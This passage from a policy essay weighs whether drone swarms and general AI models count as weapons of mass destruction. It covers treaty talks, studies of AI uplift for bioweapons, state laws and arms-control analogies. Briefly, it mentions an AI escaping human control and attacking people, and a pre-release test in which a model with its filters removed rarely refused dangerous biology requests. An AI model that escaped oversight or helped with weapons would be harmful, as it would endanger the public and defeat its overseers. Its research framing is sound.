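A swarm with one armed drone plainly isn't a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn replies that this doesn't affect the category, since almost all traditional WMD can also be trivially small. The comparison is only partly right. Nerve agent counts as a WMD in any quantity because of its type, but drones with ordinary explosives differ from other conventional weapons only in their numbers and firepower. Swarms therefore need a casualty threshold, unlike chemical weapons.

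Kallenborn accepts that governments would have to set a threshold. He proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions, but doesn't give a formula. The score would resemble the firepower scores used in war games, which combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. In the July essay, he uses a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each with a small explosive charge, which he admits is arbitrary.

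He also expects cheating. If a treaty banned swarms of more than 1,000 drones, a state might build one of 999. He thinks the limit would still help, because defenders could worry less about swarms of 10,000. It would help less if the state launched eleven swarms of 999 together, a total of almost 11,000 drones.

### What swarms would be good for

Kallenborn also assesses how well swarms would serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. He rates them highly for causing mass casualties, especially among unprotected people. He rates them as poor for assassination, because a large swarm is noisy and conspicuous and a single drone would be stealthier. Their value for keeping an enemy out of an area varies, since small drones run out of power and bad weather can ground them.

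He considers them a weak strategic deterrent because a deterrent has to be reliable, and he cites a count of 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones. But he is mainly comparing them with nuclear weapons, which most of Choussat's rogue states don't have, so his argument doesn't rule out a market among those states.

Kallenborn thinks it plausible but not certain that some state will make its swarms fully autonomous. Operators struggle to follow many drones at once, and in a 2017 RAND study about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in the focus groups showed signs of burnout. But commanders have good reason to fear that an autonomous swarm might attack their own troops or stray into a neutral country.

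### Kallenborn's proposals and his defence of the term

The study makes eight proposals. Kallenborn wants the United States and other governments to:

- declare that existing WMD treaties cover AFADS;
- agree on the size at which a swarm becomes a WMD;
- support laws and norms against fully autonomous weapons;
- develop targeting software that spares civilians;
- debate whether the use of AFADS would justify military intervention;
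- extend Security Council Resolution 1540 to ready-made AFADS and to the software that lets drones cooperate and choose targets;
- consider adding AFADS to the work of counter-WMD agencies;
- find ways to verify whether a swarm is fully autonomous.

Some of these conflict. He worries that software that spares civilians could weaken moral opposition to autonomous weapons and so help them spread. By his criteria, swarms with this software would also no longer be WMD, so the treaties he wants to apply to them would not cover them.

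Verification may be the hardest part, since full autonomy "exists primarily in code", as he writes in the Modern War Institute article. He suggests using a swarm's size as indirect evidence, because human control becomes virtually impossible beyond some number of drones. Investigators could also examine drones that defenders have brought down, but only after an attack.

Extending Resolution 1540 would be difficult for a similar reason. Software is easy to copy, which makes it harder to guard than a stock of nerve agent, and Kallenborn notes that open-source programs for controlling several drones already exist.

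In the July essay, Kallenborn defends the term "weapon of mass destruction" against critics who prefer "CBRN". He grants that "CBRN" is more precise, and often uses it himself. But he objects that any list of weapon types has trouble with new weapons, and that "CBRN" groups an acid attack with a state's chemical arsenal. He is also more cautious than in the May study, which concluded that AFADS are WMD. He now calls them "plausibly" WMD because they cause mass harm and discriminate poorly, and doesn't mention that they fail the third criterion.

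### Viveros Álvarez's legal case

In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer then on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands of drones, so it becomes unpredictable and its attacks become indiscriminate. Her argument depends mainly on the limits of human attention, whereas Kallenborn's depends on the limits of software, so by her reasoning a large swarm would remain a WMD however good its software became.

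This avoids the software-update problem, but it assumes that a weapon can discriminate only if a person supervises each part of it. Nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it. Commanders comply with the law by choosing where and when to fire, and they could do the same with thousands of drones sent against a fleet on the open sea.

Viveros Álvarez has weak legal support for her account of what distinguishes WMD from other weapons. She relies on two dissenting opinions at the International Court of Justice, both in cases about nuclear weapons. In one, from 1996, Judge Shahabuddeen referred to weapons that can "kill millions" with a single use. A swarm of a few thousand small drones wouldn't meet that standard, and neither would the chemical weapons of the First World War.

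Viveros Álvarez also argues that any use of a WMD would meet the conditions for a crime against humanity, which can take place in peacetime as well as in war. Those conditions include a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians. A swarm attack on a city would meet them and one on a column of tanks wouldn't, whether or not the swarm was called a WMD. Her better argument is that the stigma of the label could deter states from using swarms and build support for a ban, though she accepts that the label might bring no immediate restriction.

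### How states classify these weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and five protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites this precedent in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The convention's full title, given in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), refers to conventional weapons that may be deemed "to Be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". These governments therefore treat indiscriminate effects as a normal reason to restrict a conventional weapon, not as something that makes it a WMD.

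An expert group has led the recent work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the rules would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

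Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Inter Press Service's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

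The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to Politico and NPR reports cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

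The draft's wording weakened during the conference's last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed by 3:30, Løvold writes. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. This is a small advance on the old mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but states have not agreed that the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

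### What a WMD label would change in the talks

The label could add the stigma that Viveros Álvarez hopes for, but it wouldn't remove the veto. The General Assembly refers new types of WMD to the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. Even without the label, states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere and leave the objectors out, as they did with landmines.

Calling large swarms WMD could also delay talks on them. If governments agreed on the label, any state that wanted to stall could argue that a convention on conventional weapons was the wrong place to discuss them, much as the 1948 commission left WMD to another body. Russia has already held up a conference over its agenda.

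Scale is also not the main concern of campaigners for a treaty. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because machines should not decide who lives or dies. That objection applies to one drone that kills one person. A WMD threshold of 1,000 drones would exclude that drone and might make it look acceptable by comparison. The ICRC's ban would cover both the single drone and any swarm built to hunt people, without requiring agreement on how many deaths count as mass destruction.

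## Is a general AI system a WMD, or a help in making one?

A general AI system is less obviously a weapon than a drone carrying explosives, because people mostly use the model behind a chatbot to draft emails, fix software and answer questions. Those who link such systems with WMD make three claims, often without separating them, though each could be true without the others. The first is that AI is itself a WMD. The second is that AI is an enabler, meaning that it makes a WMD easier to develop, obtain or use. The third is that advanced AI would give one country a decisive military advantage, as many people thought the atomic bomb had done in 1945.

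### Is a model a weapon?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in 2017 that "weaponized AI is a weapon of mass destruction". The remark appears in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), a Future of Life Institute article about a principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, so he may have meant much the same machines as Russell. By "weaponized", he was also talking about AI that someone has already made into a weapon. That leaves only the size of its effect to argue about, and Yampolskiy gave no figure.

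A general-purpose model that nobody has weaponized doesn't meet the 1948 definition, because it isn't a weapon. It may contribute to mass deaths, but so may a chemical plant, which isn't a weapon either. The two American statutes don't cover the model either, because it isn't an explosive, a poison, a disease or a source of radiation.

An owner's purpose could make an AI system a weapon, as it can with chlorine. Suppose a state trained a model specifically to take over dams and wreck them. That system would be a weapon, and if the floods killed as many people as a large gas attack, it could reasonably be called a WMD. That would not make every chatbot built on the same technology a WMD.

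Under the widest definitions that Carus collected, which count mass disruption, an AI system that shut down a country's banks and electricity for a week could be a WMD even if hardly anyone died. But so could malware written by human hackers that did the same thing. AI would make a difference only if it made such attacks easier or bigger, and then it would again be an enabler.

President Trump's fentanyl order also covers precursor chemicals, but an AI model could be called a "precursor" only in a loose sense. A precursor chemical ends up in the finished product, whereas a model supplies information, as textbooks and chemistry teachers do. If all of those counted as WMD, the term would mean very little.

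### Wonder weapons and empowered non-experts

RAND, an American research organisation, treats military advantage and help for amateurs as separate problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee what could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. His testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems are:

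- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage;
- a broader shift in what makes countries powerful;
- non-experts who become able to develop dangerous weapons;
- AI systems that act as independent players in the world;
- instability as countries and companies race to build AGI.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the enemy can't launch one in return. Such an attack might decide a war without killing anyone directly, so it wouldn't necessarily be a WMD. However, a non-expert who used AI to make a biological weapon could kill a great many people without changing the balance of power between states.

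Mitre imagines AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to non-experts. He told the senators that knowing how to build a WMD isn't the same as building one, though he thought that AI agents might narrow that gap because they can carry out tasks as well as describe them. An AI that escaped human control and attacked people for its own reasons would be closer to an enemy than to a weapon, because nobody would be using it.

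Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that AGI would be an information technology, like the internet or the use of radio frequencies, and would have military effects only when someone connected it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant. She notes that states have made binding treaties about physical weapons, which they can count and watch each other test, but have at best reached informal arrangements about information technologies. She expects the same for AGI.

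Her argument works well against the idea that AGI is itself a bomb, but it offers less reassurance, because an attacker doesn't have to supply the hardware. Pipelines and water plants are already on networks, and she accepts that cyberattacks have made them easier to reach. She also accepts that language models could spread protected information about making WMD. So her case doesn't refute the claim that AI is an enabler, which is the only one of the three claims that researchers have tested with experiments.

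### RAND's red-team study and its critics

The experiments measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves someone's ability to do harm beyond what they could do without it. RAND ran one of the best-known early tests, using models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

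Plans from teams with an LLM scored slightly worse, averaging 3.30 against 3.52 for the teams with only the internet, but a gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough to carry out.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the team scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than the AI. An extra team of LLM specialists got the highest score, 5.24, though fewer experts marked its plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to its members' reading of published research, not to the model.

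Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND's conclusion that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. He thought this might overstate the results, because the teams in RAND's test only wrote plans. RAND expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning, and a test of planning alone can't show whether an LLM would help with laboratory work.

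The history of bioterrorism suggests that attackers usually fail for reasons a better plan wouldn't fix. RAND cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total. (RAND gives the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.02 percent.) This record is somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor guide to future attacks if a new tool removes one of the causes of failure.

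Another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached almost the opposite conclusion less than two years later. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They report that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

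They dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down. Safety assessments often treat it as a barrier that a chatbot can't remove. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complicated chemistry needed to make explosives. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed, but not how many others tried and failed, and he wasn't working with living organisms. The conversations show that a model can put the necessary knowledge into words, but not that a beginner could act on it.

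### Trials with novices

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested" in an October update. Two studies from February 2026 help explain why, because they tested novices on different kinds of work and got different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with only internet access answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, while those who also had LLMs answered more than 17 percent correctly. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose roughly three and a half times. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well. Novices with LLMs often came close to human experts or beat them.

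*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. Access to LLMs didn't help novices complete the sequence of tasks chosen in advance as the main measure, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial can't rule out a real effect. The LLM group did better at growing cells, needing fewer attempts and less time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

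These results are consistent with each other if AI provides much of the knowledge people lack but little of the practical skill. This reading supports the view that tacit knowledge matters. But the laboratory trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 both the models and the concerns about them had changed.

### What developers and testers found in late 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it, including a version without its biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but reports mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up in biology.

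Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when its filters were off. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, and can also put separate filters around it. After SecureBio reported the finding, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The amount of help a user can get may therefore depend as much on the safeguards as on the model's knowledge, and a developer can change the safeguards within weeks.

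OpenAI has also begun to test whether its models can do research as well as answer questions about it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model had to estimate whether each of 21 experiments would support a hypothesis. The experimental results came from seven academics and were unpublished. In another test, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. If AI and robots could do the practical work, a beginner's lack of skill would matter much less. But a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory, so success in one would be only a first sign that they could do that work.

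The most worrying users may be trained scientists, because they already have much of the practical skill that the novices in the February trial lacked. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. "Could support" doesn't mean that anyone intended to make a weapon.

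### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons compared

Most uplift research is about biology, and its results don't apply to every kind of WMD. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) compared all three main kinds by interviewing and surveying specialists about the next five to ten years. They wrote the paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which released it in January 2026. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's counter-WMD agency, funded the work.

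AI makes less difference to who can get nuclear weapons than to who can get other weapons of mass destruction. It can help with design and simulation, but it can't produce enriched uranium or plutonium, which still takes huge facilities. Bajema and Zarka see more danger in existing nuclear powers, several of which are already trying out AI in early warning and targeting, where a mistake could escalate a crisis.

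For biological weapons, AI helps most with early research, because much of modern biology is already digital data. It helps much less with the later stages, which depend on living organisms that behave unpredictably. The specialists thought AI would most help state programmes and scientists who know the biology but have never made a weapon.

AI offers smaller gains for chemical weapons. It can speed up research and the search for materials, but traditional chemical weapons already work, so their makers have little reason to look for new ones. Production still takes suitable equipment and skilled chemists willing to handle substances that could kill them.

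Across all three, the respondents saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps capable groups more than beginners. They thought the most immediate danger was in planning attacks and in disinformation, which could spread panic and hamper the response to an attack. Bajema and Zarka add that the threat also depends on intent. Few terrorist groups have seriously pursued biological weapons, even though the information has become easier to find over the past 30 years, and guns and bombs are easier to get and control.

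These are the opinions of a fairly small group. Between 29 and 53 people answered most of the core biological questions, 20 to 42 the nuclear ones, and 17 to 34 the chemical ones. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies. The two authors also warn that their assessment could quickly become outdated, especially if AI and robots start doing hands-on work together.

### Laws about enabling harm

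US lawmakers have regulated AI models for the harm they could enable, without calling them WMD. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute in ways such as giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for assessing and reducing these risks.

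New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a model causes or materially enables. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

Fifty injuries would be a low threshold for "mass destruction". But a state that only wants a company to publish a safety plan doesn't have to decide what counts as mass destruction, so it avoids the dispute over thresholds in Kallenborn's definition of drone swarms.

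The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. However, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use such different methods and baselines that regulators struggle to compare their results.

### Borrowing from nuclear policy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further and urge governments to copy parts of WMD policy. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could win a nuclear war. They also propose nonproliferation for AI, in which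 governments would keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and rogue states, much as they guard uranium and plutonium.

The analogy is weaker on deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so governments must judge from outside how close a secret project is to succeeding, and a wrong guess could start a war.

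In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and the *Slaughterbots* critic Paul Scharre give three reasons why AI is hard to bring under arms control. First, it is a general-purpose technology, so a ban on military AI would be like nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Second, it is still developing, and states are bad at predicting how new weapons will work. Before the First World War they banned poison gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany then released it from canisters at Ypres. Third, inspectors can't tell from the outside what software does, and a state could update it as soon as they left.

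Nuclear weapons have been easier to inspect than AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring what an AI system might do.

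Lamberth and Scharre also observe that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that aren't especially useful. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive bombs because they find them valuable. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty on the grounds that AI would be decisive in war, since the more decisive it is, the less willing states will be to give it up.

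The two works come closest to agreeing on chip controls. Chips are physical objects, a few countries control key steps in making them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Lamberth and Scharre think limits on chips could work even if some leaked through, because a developer needs so many. But the computing needed for a given result keeps falling. On one image-recognition test, it halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If language models improved at that rate, then three years after a model was trained at California's 10²⁶ threshold, a developer could match it with a sixteenth of the computing, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

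Chip controls also do little about existing models, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, and Meta later let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models Brent and McKelvey tested. Chip limits might stop a rival state from training the next leading model, but a terrorist group looking for a "malicious mentor" could use a copy of an old one.
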